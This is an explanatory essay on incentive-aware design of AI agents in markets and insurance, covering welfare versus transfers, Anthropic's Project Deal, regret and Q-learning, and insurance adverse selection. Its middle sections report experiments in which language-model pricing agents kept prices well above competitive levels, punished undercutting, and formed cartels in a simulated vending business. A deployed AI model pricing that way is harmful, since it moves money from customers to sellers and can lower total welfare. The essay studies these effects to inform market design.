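# Designing AI agents for markets and insurance so that their responses to incentives serve welfare

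## AI agents in markets and the meaning of welfare

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as posting a price, placing an order or signing a deal, rather than only giving answers. It acts for an owner, such as a traveller whose assistant books a hotel room or an oil company whose software sets the price at the pump. AI agents change what they do when payments, rules or rivals change, and an agent that does well for its owner can leave people worse off overall. Incentive-aware design means designing an agent, or the rules around it, with those changes in mind. The phrase comes from *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), in which Helou calls for "incentive-aware design for safe and welfare-aligned AI in markets and insurance". Hadfield and Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), and Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), had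 already asked the wider question of what rules and institutions an economy of such agents would need.

### What AI agents do in markets at the end of 2026

Pricing is the oldest of these jobs. Hadfield and Koh note that algorithms already drive price setting on digital platforms. Pricing algorithms also reached Germany's petrol stations in 2017. Much of this software is far simpler than a language model. It tracks sales and rivals' prices and adjusts its own prices in response.

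Shopping agents are new. Muse, a personal agent from Meta, can buy from businesses across the internet for consumers in the United States. It pays through Link, a wallet from the payment company Stripe. Stripe says Muse can check out directly at more than a million businesses and pays elsewhere with a single-use virtual card. The consumer approves each total in the chat.

AI agents still handle only small sums. They placed $20 million of orders through Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times figure cited by Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. Stripe had processed $40 billion in total over the same shopping days a year earlier, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in two thousand. Low trust is probably one reason. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have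 used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction.

Both insurers and their customers are starting to use AI agents. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes German pet insurance claims in 2025, 49.7% of which were processed fully automatically. In Australia, Allianz uses a team of seven agents to process claims for food that spoils in a power cut. One agent plans the work, another verifies that the policy covers spoiled food, and a third checks the weather, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. Processing time for claims under 500 Australian dollars fell from about seven days to less than one. The Zebra and Insurify have opened their insurance marketplaces to consumers' own agents, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026). The American insurer Allstate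 plans to launch a personal agent for customers early in 2027. Its chief executive, Tom Wilson, told analysts that "we're now marketing to machines and people", according to Hemenway's *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (2026).

The best-documented case of negotiation is Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then bargained with one another for a week without human approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

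Anthropic also ran the market three more times without carrying out the deals. In two of the four runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price, which was $12.

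### Welfare and transfers

Welfare is the combined benefit to everyone affected, usually measured as total surplus, the sum of what each party gains. An agent can do better for its owner without increasing welfare, as one sale in Anthropic's experiment shows. The same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer in different runs, for $38 when a Haiku agent represented the seller and $65 when an Opus agent did. The extra $27 went from the buyer to the seller, so total surplus did not change.

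Suppose the seller would have accepted anything above $30 for the bike and the buyer would have paid up to $80. At $38, the seller gains $8 and the buyer gains $42. At $65, the seller gains $35 and the buyer gains $15. Total surplus is $50 in both cases. The $27 difference in price is a transfer, which moves money between parties without itself creating or destroying value, so the stronger agent did much better for its owner but did not increase welfare.

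Stronger agents can add to welfare when they find trades that would otherwise not happen. The experiment gives some evidence of this, since Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. But total surplus does not measure how the gains are divided. People with the weaker agent lost money and did not notice, as participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is the midpoint). The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the model, trading in a friendly market, which limits how far the result generalizes.

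Tomašev and colleagues propose a remedy for inequality between agents, borrowed from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, and the users' agents would bid with it for shared resources such as computing power. The auction passes Dworkin's "envy test" if no user would rather have another user's resources and leftover currency. They concede that a more capable agent may still bid better, so equal budgets do not guarantee a fair auction. A fair allocation can also produce less total welfare than the best attainable one, a loss that economists call the price of fairness.

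### When self-interested trade serves welfare

Economists have good reason to expect self-interest to serve welfare in ordinary trade. People accept a deal when they expect to gain from it, so a voluntary sale normally creates some surplus. Competition then determines which sales happen. When many buyers and sellers face one price, buyers who value the good above that price get it from sellers who can supply it for less, so reallocating the goods could not raise the total surplus.

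Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu turned this reasoning into theorems in the 1950s. According to the first welfare theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can gain without somebody else losing. According to the second, which needs stronger conditions, competitive trade can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome if society first redistributes what people start with.

Hadfield and Koh use these theorems as their benchmark, and in one respect AI agents bring real markets closer to it. Learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies all take human time. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect agents to do much of this at very low cost. In a note reproduced in Cowen's *The economics of agents* (2026), Patrick Collison, who runs Stripe, asks how markets would look if people always spent at least ten hours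 researching a purchase. He expects that better products would win more often. This is conjecture from someone with a commercial stake, and Collison grants that it depends on the agent taking the consumer's side.

The theorems also need conditions that often fail. They assume there are no externalities, which are costs or benefits of a choice that fall on someone other than the chooser. For example, residents breathe the exhaust from a delivery van, but the harm does not appear in the haulier's accounts. Fast automated markets can also produce externalities. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes, wiping out about $1 trillion. Tomašev and colleagues treat automated trading as the likely trigger, while Hadfield and Koh write only that it probably made the crash worse. On either account, trading programs pursuing private goals imposed losses on people who had no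 part in their decisions.

Market power violates another condition, that no buyer or seller is large enough to move the price. A seller with market power can gain by selling less at a higher price, but the surplus from the lost sales disappears. Agents could strengthen or weaken competition. Easier search makes sellers compete harder, but Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which independent pricing agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level, as well as real-world evidence from German petrol stations. Cowen expects suppliers to try to collude through agents, perhaps without the merchants intending it, though he also expects this collusion to break down occasionally.

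Hidden information is another problem. A driver knows how often they check their phone at the wheel, but the insurer has to guess. If the insurer charges careful and careless drivers the same price, that price is wrong for both, and some careful drivers go without cover that would have been worth buying at a price that matched their risk.

AI agents add a difficulty to the textbook list. The theorems assume that a buyer's choices reflect the buyer's own preferences, but an agent works from an incomplete description of them. In Anthropic's experiment, one agent bought its owner the exact model of snowboard that the owner already had. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two kinds of harm. The first is that the owner gets the wrong goods, as if the owner had made the mistake in person. The second is that prices may stop reflecting what people want. This second harm disappears if each buyer is small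 and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But when millions of people use copies of the same few models, the agents' mistakes are likely to match. The effect on consumers can still go either way. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which distorted choices lower market prices enough to leave consumers better off, even after counting the mistakes.

### One choice, worked through

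Helou simulates an agent that has to reach a goal and can take three actions. "Fast" gets there quickly and pollutes heavily, "slow" pollutes moderately, and "detour" leaves the agent worse off than the other two but reduces the pollution that has built up. A single choice with made-up numbers shows the problem. The middle column gives each action's benefit to other people relative to "fast".

| Action | Worth to the agent | Worth to others | Welfare |
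|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Slow | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Detour | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The agent compares 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 and picks the fast action, which gives welfare of 1.0 when 1.5 was possible. The agent has made no error, because no other action would serve its owner's goal better. A more capable agent would make the same choice more reliably. On these numbers, the agent ranks the actions in exactly the reverse order of their welfare.

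A payment can change the agent's choice. A principal is a party that sets payments or terms to influence another party's choice, such as an insurer that offers a discount for safe driving. (Shahidi and colleagues use the word for the party called the owner here.) If the people who suffer the pollution act together as principal and offer 0.5 whenever the agent takes the detour, the detour is worth 1.1 to the agent, more than the 1.0 it gets from fast. The others keep 0.4 of their 0.9, where before they had nothing. Welfare is 1.5, because the payment is a transfer and cancels out of the sum. Any payment between 0.4 and 0.9 leaves both sides better off. Below 0.4 the agent stays with fast, and above 0.9 the others pay more than the detour is worth to them.

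A payment in that range is hard to find. The owner has an incentive to overstate what the detour costs, and if the pollution affects a thousand people, each of them would prefer the other 999 to pay. Helou proposes a method for a principal to learn the necessary payments by trial and error while the agent is also still learning.

Such a method works only if the agent responds to the payments. One way to measure this is regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by choosing the best single option in every round. If the offer of 0.5 stands for 100 rounds and the agent chooses fast every time, it earns 100. Taking the detour every time would have earned it 110, so its regret is 10. If an agent's regret per round shrinks towards zero, a principal can eventually steer it with money.

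With the same numbers, the result is worse when two agents affect each other. Suppose the amount in the "others" column for each agent's choice goes to the other agent's owner. If both agents go fast, each owner gets 1.0. If both take the detour, each owner gets 0.6 from their own agent's choice and 0.9 from the other's, for a total of 1.5. But if one agent then switches to fast, its owner gets 1.9 and the other owner gets 0.6. Each agent gets more for its owner by going fast, whatever the other does, so both go fast and each owner gets 1.0 instead of 1.5. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Shahidi and colleagues warn that the same can happen across a whole market, where adopting an agent can be rational for each consumer and firm and the result can still be poor for all of them.

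### Three questions

The example leads to three questions: how agents respond to incentives, how welfare differs from performance, and what design can do about the difference.

The arithmetic assumes an agent that reliably takes the larger number, which real agents may not do. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models choose much as a textbook maximiser would, but also cite researchers who dispute whether the models have stable preferences at all. They argue that training makes an agent optimise something, but that its developers cannot be sure what. Instructions also have uncertain effects. Some participants in Anthropic's market told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on the price after adjusting for the higher asking prices these participants had set.

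Welfare is harder to observe than performance. A firm's accounts record how well its agent performs for the firm but not how the agent affects everyone else, so the firm can test the agent thoroughly and never learn that a different behavior would have been better for welfare. To find out, the firm has to measure those wider effects separately.

Designers can use insurance contracts, market rules, training and testing as well as payments. Tomašev and colleagues argue for settling the rules in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and people will often be unable to supervise them as they act. They classify agent economies by whether they were planned or emerged on their own, and by how easily trouble in them can spread to the human economy. Without a change of course, they expect an unplanned economy from which trouble spreads easily. No single company or government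 controls how easily it spreads, so isolating the agent economy takes agreement among many parties. Each may gain by staying connected, so the parties who would have to write the rules face the two-agent problem themselves.

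## How pricing agents respond to incentives and to each other

A seller can test a pricing agent on past sales before putting it to work, but those sales don't show how a rival will react to the agent's prices. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs each of them $1. Every day, 100 customers buy one each from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The rival charged $1.80 every day last month, so the best price on those records is $1.79, which earns $79 a day. But once the agent charges $1.79, the rival loses all its customers and has good reason to cut its own price to $1.78. If it does, the agent earns nothing at $1.79.

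Machine learning researchers call this problem performative prediction, meaning that acting on a prediction changes the outcome. Retraining on fresh data does not fix it, because each new version of the agent changes the data again. If both shops retrain every night, they undercut each other by a cent a day until the price reaches about $1.02. That price is the best one for the data the agent now generates, yet the shop earns only $1 a day. If the rival instead matched the agent's latest price, the agent could earn $50 a day by charging $2, but a test against old prices would never reveal this.

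A designer needs a response model to predict what happens after deployment. The model describes how an agent's choices change when payoffs, rules or rivals change.

### Four response models

In the simplest response model, one-round best response, the agent picks the price each day that would earn the most if its rival repeated yesterday's price. Two such shops starting at $2 cut their prices until both charge $1.02. Each then earns $1 a day and would still earn $1 if it cut its price to $1.01, so neither gains by changing its price. Equal prices of $1.02 are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the one-day game, as are equal prices of $1.01 and $1.00. Any price above $1.02 is supracompetitive.

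External-regret learning needs less information because the agent can adjust its prices using only its own past earnings. External regret is the difference between what the agent would have earned by always charging the best single price and what it actually earned. Under the model's assumptions, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Small external regret does not guarantee low prices. Suppose both shops charge $2.00, $1.50, $1.25 and $1.25 over four days and then repeat the cycle. Each earns $50, $25, $12.50 and $12.50, or $100 per cycle. The best single price would have been $1.99, which would have won every customer on the first day and none on the other three, earning $99. Neither shop has any regret, yet customers pay $1.50 on average.

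Swap-regret learning sets a stricter standard. Swap regret is calculated by finding the best replacement for each price the agent has used, on only the days it used that price, and adding up the gains. In the four-day cycle, replacing $2.00 with $1.99 gains $49, replacing $1.50 with $1.49 gains $24, and replacing $1.25 with $1.24 gains $11.50 on each of two days. The swap regret is $96 per cycle, so a swap-regret learner would abandon the cycle. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that two swap-regret learners in this kind of market eventually earn no more than the margin of a single price step. In the two shops, that is $1 a day.

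Both measures of regret treat the rival's prices as fixed. Charging $1.99 on the first day would have earned $99 only if the rival had still charged $2.00. The lower price might also have led the rival to charge less afterwards, and neither measure includes the resulting loss.

Q-learning can take such reactions into account. The agent keeps a table with an entry, called Q, for every combination of a situation and a price. The situation is usually the two prices from the previous round, and Q estimates the total profit that will follow. After each round the agent updates one entry:

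new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + d × best Q in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate and d is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar earned one round later. If α = 0.15, d = 0.95, the old entry is 800, the round earns 50 and the best entry in the new situation is 900, then the new entry is 0.85 × 800 + 0.15 × (50 + 0.95 × 900), or about 816. The agent sometimes tries a random price, but less and less often as it learns. Because the situation includes the rival's last price, the agent can learn to keep its price high while the rival does and to cut it when the rival cuts.

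### When high prices can last

The threat of a price war can keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two shops each charge $2 and earn $50 a day. One of them could cut its price by a cent and take almost the whole $100 for a day, but the other would then sell at cost forever, and neither would earn anything again. If a dollar earned tomorrow is worth d dollars today, sharing the market is worth 50 + 50d + 50d² + … = 50/(1 − d) to each shop, while undercutting is worth about 100. Sharing is at least as good if 50/(1 − d) ≥ 100, which means d must be at least 0.5.

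*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for two sellers. The lowest d that sustains a high price is the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the cheating profit and the price-war profit. For the two shops, that is (100 − 50)/(100 − 0), or 0.5 again. Both sellers have to be this patient, since one impatient seller is enough to start the price war. Poor information raises the threshold. If the rival notices only half of all price cuts, the shops' threshold rises to 50/(50 + 0.5 × 50), or about 0.67. Adding sellers also raises it, to 0.75 with four shops, because each has a smaller share to protect.

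Software that changes prices every hour easily meets these thresholds. If a dollar lost even 1% of its value every half hour, a dollar next year would be worth almost nothing. An owner who cares at all about next year's profit therefore has a d very close to 1 per round.

The condition shows that high prices can last, but not that agents will reach them. Charging $1.02 forever is also an equilibrium for patient shops, and so is almost any price in between. Only experiments can show which price a given pair of agents will settle on.

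Calvano and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two Q-learning agents sold similar but not identical products, so the more expensive seller lost only some of its customers. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without any way to communicate. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that they also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. But Frick (2026) reports in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that the learning took about a million rounds, and at one round an hour this would take more than a century.

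In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents into the same market for 300 rounds, told them to maximise long-run profit and let them keep notes. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. How high they went depended on seemingly harmless wording in the prompt, and the agents' notes often included concerns about price wars.

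At German petrol stations, margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years where neighbouring competitors had both adopted pricing software, but did not change significantly where only one had.

Whether any of this counts as collusion is partly a legal question. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), regulators have traditionally looked for an explicit deal. Agents in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, have formed cartels, but the agents in the experiments discussed here could not talk to each other.

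### One language model, two very different prices

In the four response models, a programmer writes the agent's goal as a formula. A language-model agent gets its goal from a prompt, and its memory is the text its owner feeds back to it. Such an agent may pass up a profitable price cut because it expects the rival to respond. Whether it does depends on its deployment configuration, which consists of the owner's choices of prompt, memory, input data, output format and how often the agent acts.

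Bichler and colleagues tested how much the configuration matters. Their main market works like the two shops. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, customers pay at most 0.36, and all 1,000 units of demand go to the cheapest seller or are split evenly between sellers tied for the lowest price. Sellers mostly choose from 21 evenly spaced prices. With two sellers, the one-round Nash equilibria have both charging the same price, which can be any of the three lowest, from 0.100 to 0.126.

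Conventional learning algorithms mostly compete in this market. When seven of them were paired with each other and with themselves for 10 million rounds, the price ended in the competitive range in 25 of the 28 pairings. It usually ended there even with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that maximises long-run profit, so a long-run goal does not by itself lead to high prices.

The researchers then gave the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, two main configurations.

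| | Point-price configuration | Distribution configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One price | A probability for each of 21 prices |
| Decides | Every round | Every 25 rounds |
| History shown | Last 100 rounds, one by one | Summary of results at each price over 75 rounds |
| Rival's price | Shown | Hidden |
| Instruction | Maximise long-run profit | Choose prices that perform well |
| Customers' share of surplus when two such agents compete | 15% | 95% |

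In the central result, shown in the last row, two point-price agents kept prices far above the competitive range, while two distribution agents' prices soon fell to the bottom of it. A variant of the distribution configuration with the profit-seeking instruction and a decision every 50 rounds also gave customers 95%, so the instruction alone does not explain the difference.

The high prices in this market only transfer money from customers to sellers, because every customer buys at any price up to 0.36. Bichler and colleagues also ran a market with differentiated products, in which customers can choose not to buy. In that market, welfare was 12.9% lower than under competitive prices with the point-price agents, and 0.8% lower with the 50-round distribution configuration.

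Experiments in the second market tested which parts of the configuration affect prices. The price index is 0 at the one-round Nash price and 1 at the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Asking for a distribution instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, as did replacing the round-by-round history with a summary. The full distribution configuration lowered it to 0.13. Each variant had only five runs, and results varied widely within some variants, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

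The agents' notes are consistent with their prices. When agents saw the full history and the rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival, whichever form of output they used. When they saw only a summary of their own results, 3–6% of their notes did. An agent's notes may not reflect how it reaches a decision.

Owners may have good reason to adopt either kind of agent. Against four conventional learners, the distribution agent earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds. It mostly undercut them, because they were still experimenting with high prices and needed at least 100,000 rounds to settle. This advantage depends on the rival learning slowly. In one run, a point-price agent faced an algorithm that used the posted prices to calculate what every other price would have earned. The algorithm stayed just below the agent's price and took 71% of the profit.

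Hiding rivals' prices does not always restore competition either. Bichler and colleagues paired a point-price agent with a version of the distribution agent that decided every round. When both could see each other's prices, the market price settled at 0.356, near the ceiling, and the distribution agent earned 66% of the profit by pricing one step below its rival in a third of the rounds. When the distribution agent could not see its rival's price, the average price fell to 0.26, still more than twice the competitive level. The agent had learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because its rival kept returning to them.

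Each of these mixed markets was run only once, as were the markets with more sellers, so the results show what can happen but not how often. The market with three point-price agents ended at an average price of 0.26, and the one with four ended at the ceiling of 0.36. The three-seller markets that combined both kinds of agent all ended at or near competitive prices. These results show that prices are hard to predict from the model's name, and an audit that examined only the model and the prompt would miss the settings that moved prices most.

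### Markets that mix different agents

Lee kept the configuration fixed and varied the model. Four sellers with differentiated products ran on the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning set as low as possible. Lee instructed each seller only to maximise long-run profit and gave it basic facts such as its costs and the number of sellers. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

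The table shows eight of the combinations. The profit index is 0 at competitive profit and 1 at monopoly profit. The consumer index is 1 at the competitive price and 0 at the monopoly price.

| Sellers | Profit index | Consumer index | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 0.21 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | −0.19 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.76 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0 |
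| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | −0.01 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.32 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.69 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.94 | 5 |

The GPT row shows why profit is a poor guide to competition. GPT sellers earned less than competitive profit because their average price drifted up to 2.62, so high that many customers left. Both customers and sellers were worse off than under a monopoly.

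Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The profit index averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets, a difference that was not statistically significant. Prices depended instead on which models were present. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them. A market with two Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at a higher price.

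Sellers that kept the price high gained less than those that slightly undercut them. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference moved about a quarter of the possible monopoly gain from the Gemini sellers to the DeepSeek sellers. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Economists have long predicted that human price leaders would gain less than their followers, who undercut them slightly and take the sales.

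The ranking of models will soon be out of date, and some of the effects of mixing are uncertain. None of the seven comparisons between a mixed market and its single-model counterparts stayed significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The result for the market with one seller of each model has the best support, because it held up in a second test and was almost the same in two separate batches of runs.

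Keppo and colleagues tested how differences in patience and information, the two conditions in their threshold formula, affect prices. They used an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and ran each pairing ten times, with up to 1,000 rounds per run. Two agents told to use a discount factor of 0.95 settled 22% above the competitive price. Two agents told to use 0, so that only the current round counted, settled at the competitive price. A pair with one agent of each kind settled 10% above it. When both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, they settled 7% above the competitive price.

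Other differences between agents had less predictable effects. When a language-model agent competed with a Q-learning agent, their prices never settled and ended 2–8% above the competitive level. But when the same model competed with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model, prices ended 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as with two equal models. The larger model held a steady price early on, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

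With GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, prices also stayed high when the agents differed in patience or information. Two patient agents settled 57% above the competitive price, compared with 36% for the pair with different patience and 42% for the pair with different information. These differences lowered prices, but prices stayed far enough above the competitive level that "fragility" overstates the effect.

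Keppo and colleagues report that prices fell from 36% above the competitive level with three sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages need a correction because the paper measures all three against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Lee's market has the same costs and demand, and its competitive price for four sellers is 1.33. The four-seller price of 1.63 is 23% above that level. Adding a fourth and fifth seller did lower prices, but by less than the reported percentages suggest.

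### High prices without a strategy

Some researchers argue that much of the reported collusion is an artefact of how the learning algorithms are set up. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) makes the clearest case for this. In its model, two algorithms act as sellers and repeatedly choose a high or a low price. Each earns more if both choose high than if both choose low, but a seller earns the most by choosing low while its rival chooses high. Each algorithm has data only on its own choices and earnings, and no information that a rival exists.

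Now suppose both sellers run identical software that makes no random choices, so they always change prices together. Both try the high price and earn, say, 0.6 each, then both try the low price and earn 0.3. Each program estimates that the high price earns more and keeps charging it, without any threat or punishment from the other. Neither has ever charged the low price while the other charged the high one, so neither has data showing that this would have earned 1.

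The pattern breaks if each learner keeps trying a random price now and then, because the two choices sometimes differ and the low price starts to look better. Douglas and colleagues prove that high prices never last when both learners keep exploring like this, and always emerge when both are fully deterministic. When both explore at first and then stop, high prices sometimes emerge, depending on chance events early on. Determinism may also explain an exception in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues. A learner called UCB, which always picks the price with the most optimistic profit estimate, stayed near the price ceiling when it played against itself.

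To separate learned punishment from a failure to learn, Frick trained pairs of agents with soft actor-critic, a newer kind of algorithm that can generalise from one price to similar ones. After 50,000 rounds, Frick froze what the agents had learned, forced one of them to make the most profitable one-round price cut, and compared its later profits with what it would have earned otherwise. In 36% of the tests, the cut did not raise the agent's profits. The rival responded by cutting its own price for one round, and both agents then gradually raised their prices again. In the other 64%, the cut was profitable, so the rival's response was too weak to deter it, though the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent.

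The 36% share of unprofitable price cuts is not all evidence of learned punishment, because cutting a price gains little when prices are already low. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, the share was even higher, at 41%. The test is therefore informative only when read alongside the price level. The evidence on learning speed is clearer. At one round an hour, 50,000 rounds take about six years, whereas Q-learning would need a century.

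Language models learn faster still, but the high prices in Lee's experiment do not seem to come from careful threats to punish undercutting. After round 30, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their price only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at the opening 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

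Customers pay the same high price whether threats or inertia sustain it, but the cause affects how long it lasts. Learned punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, so a new agent has little reason to try it, whereas any rival can profit by undercutting sellers who keep prices high out of inertia. Even so, prices stayed high in Lee's markets when the DeepSeek sellers undercut Gemini, because a small undercut was enough to take the extra sales.

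### If the agents are not rational

These results raise doubts about using incentives to predict what agents do, because such predictions assume that choices follow payoffs, and some of these agents' choices did not. Lee's GPT sellers made no profit calculations in their notes. Their rule was to stay close to their rivals' prices, and in 14 of 20 markets the price drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. A tax or discount that changed their profits might not have affected that rule. When told to care only about the current round, Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini agents charged 1.05, barely above cost, although the profit-maximising price was about 1.47.

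The agents responded in the direction that theory predicts. Keppo and colleagues tried two models, and with both, prices fell when they made one or both agents impatient or hid the rival's past prices from one agent. A designer can use such results to decide in which direction to change an incentive. To set the size of a payment, the designer also needs to know how strongly agents respond, because an agent that responds half as strongly as theory predicts may not change its choice at all.

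Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that the rational model will fit better as AI improves, and call it "future-proof". They reason that an AI agent is already an algorithm that optimises something, and that profit-seeking companies will build or train agents to weigh payment against cost. They concede that agents respond to incentives less clearly than people do, and that how they respond depends on training. In experiments they describe, agents could predict what a task would need but did not always make the best use of a budget.

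This argument is a forecast, and the evidence for it is thin. One of its main examples is a change that lowered the default effort level of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The company made that change in response to costs, so it doesn't show that a model would respond to a payment. Better reasoning would also leave much of the pricing problem unsolved, because the repeated game has many equilibria. Two perfectly rational agents could settle on $1.02 or on $2.

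A designer can also observe the agents and fit a response model to what they do. Bichler and colleagues did this for their distribution agent. Their model gives each price a score:

score = recent profit at that price − penalty for recent failures to sell − penalty for each step above the price used most often

Prices with higher scores get higher probabilities. The model then blends these probabilities with the agent's recent prices, because the agent tended to repeat them. The fitted penalty for failures was close to zero, so the downward drift in prices came almost entirely from the agent's reluctance to try higher ones.

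The researchers tested this simple model of the agent's habits by putting it in the agent's place in runs they had not used for fitting. Its final prices differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average, about one and a half price steps. The alternatives, including a textbook model of self-interest that best-responds to the rival's recent prices, were off by 0.033 to 0.074.

The fitted model does not describe the point-price agent, even though both agents run on the same language model. An agent that behaved as the fitted model describes would also have regret that grows in proportion to time against certain fixed sequences of rival prices, so a principal could not count on steering it with money. The model also describes behavior only under the rules that produced the data, and a new payment or market rule may change that behavior, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. The designer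 therefore has to observe the agents again whenever a rule changes or an owner changes the configuration.

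## Insurance when customers, insurers and their agents respond to each other

A shop's price affects how much it sells, but hardly affects what each item costs to supply. An insurer's price affects both, because the cost of a policy depends on who buys it and what they do afterwards. Helou counts premiums, deductibles, coverage limits and exclusions as incentives that influence what customers report, how much risk they take and the underlying risk itself. (A deductible is the part of each loss that the customer pays, and an exclusion is a kind of loss that the policy does not cover.)

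The simplest case is a customer's decision whether to report an accident. Suppose a claim raises next year's premium by $300. A driver with a $250 dent will pay for the repair and not report it, so the insurer's records will show fewer accidents than happened. A model trained on those records will predict too few accidents.

The other two responses arise because customers know things that insurers do not. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (Kurz, 2025) gives the standard distinction: customers' private knowledge of their own risk leads to adverse selection, and their private control over their actions after signing leads to moral hazard.

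### How a single premium drives customers away

Adverse selection is the tendency of high-risk customers to buy, and low-risk customers to leave, when an insurer charges both the same price. Suppose an insurer serves three equally large groups with expected losses of $200, $400 and $900 a year. Customers dislike uncertainty, so each will pay up to 30% more than their expected loss, or $260, $520 and $1,170. The insurer cannot tell the groups apart and has no other costs, so it charges everyone the average expected loss of $500.

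The first group won't pay $500 for cover it values at $260, so it leaves. The remaining customers have an average loss of $650. The insurer is now losing an average of $150 per customer, so it raises the premium to $650. The second group would have stayed at $500 but won't pay more than $520, so it leaves too. Only the third group remains, at a premium of $900.

No lower premium would have saved the market. At $520, the second and third groups would both buy, but the insurer would lose $130 per policy. At $260, everyone would buy, but the insurer would lose $240 per policy.

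The welfare loss is the surplus from the policies customers no longer buy. Cover for a first-group customer is worth $260 and costs $200 on average, a surplus of $60. For the second group the surplus is $120. For every three customers, one from each group, the market loses $180 of a possible $450 in surplus. The insurer's data also gets worse. Its newest records show an average loss of $900, so a model retrained on them gives the insurer no reason to try a lower price.

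If customers review their cover only at renewal, this collapse takes a couple of years. A buying agent that compares offers every day could make it happen as fast as the contracts allow. Agents could also undo a shared premium where the law requires everyone to have cover, as it does for drivers in many countries. A rival insurer that recognises low-risk drivers could offer them $210, and their agents would find the offer at once. The first insurer would then have to charge everyone else more. Total surplus would stay the same because everyone would still have cover, but high-risk drivers would lose their subsidy from low-risk drivers. Both outcomes are predictions from a simple model.

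An agent could also help its owner stay insured by proving to the insurer that the owner is low-risk. But this puts pressure on other customers to prove their risk too. Once the first group has done so and pays $200, the customers who offer no proof have an average loss of $650. The second group then has to prove its own risk to get cover for $400, and the insurer can assume that anyone who still keeps their data private belongs to the third group.

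The result is risk-based pricing, in which each group pays a premium equal to its own expected loss. The table compares it with the collapsed market and with a law that makes everyone buy insurance at $500. Each cell shows one customer's gain, which is the most they would pay minus the premium.

| Arrangement | First group | Second group | Third group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single voluntary premium, after the collapse | 0 | 0 | 270 | 270 |
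| Risk-based premiums | 60 | 120 | 270 | 450 |
| Compulsory cover at $500 | −240 | 20 | 670 | 450 |

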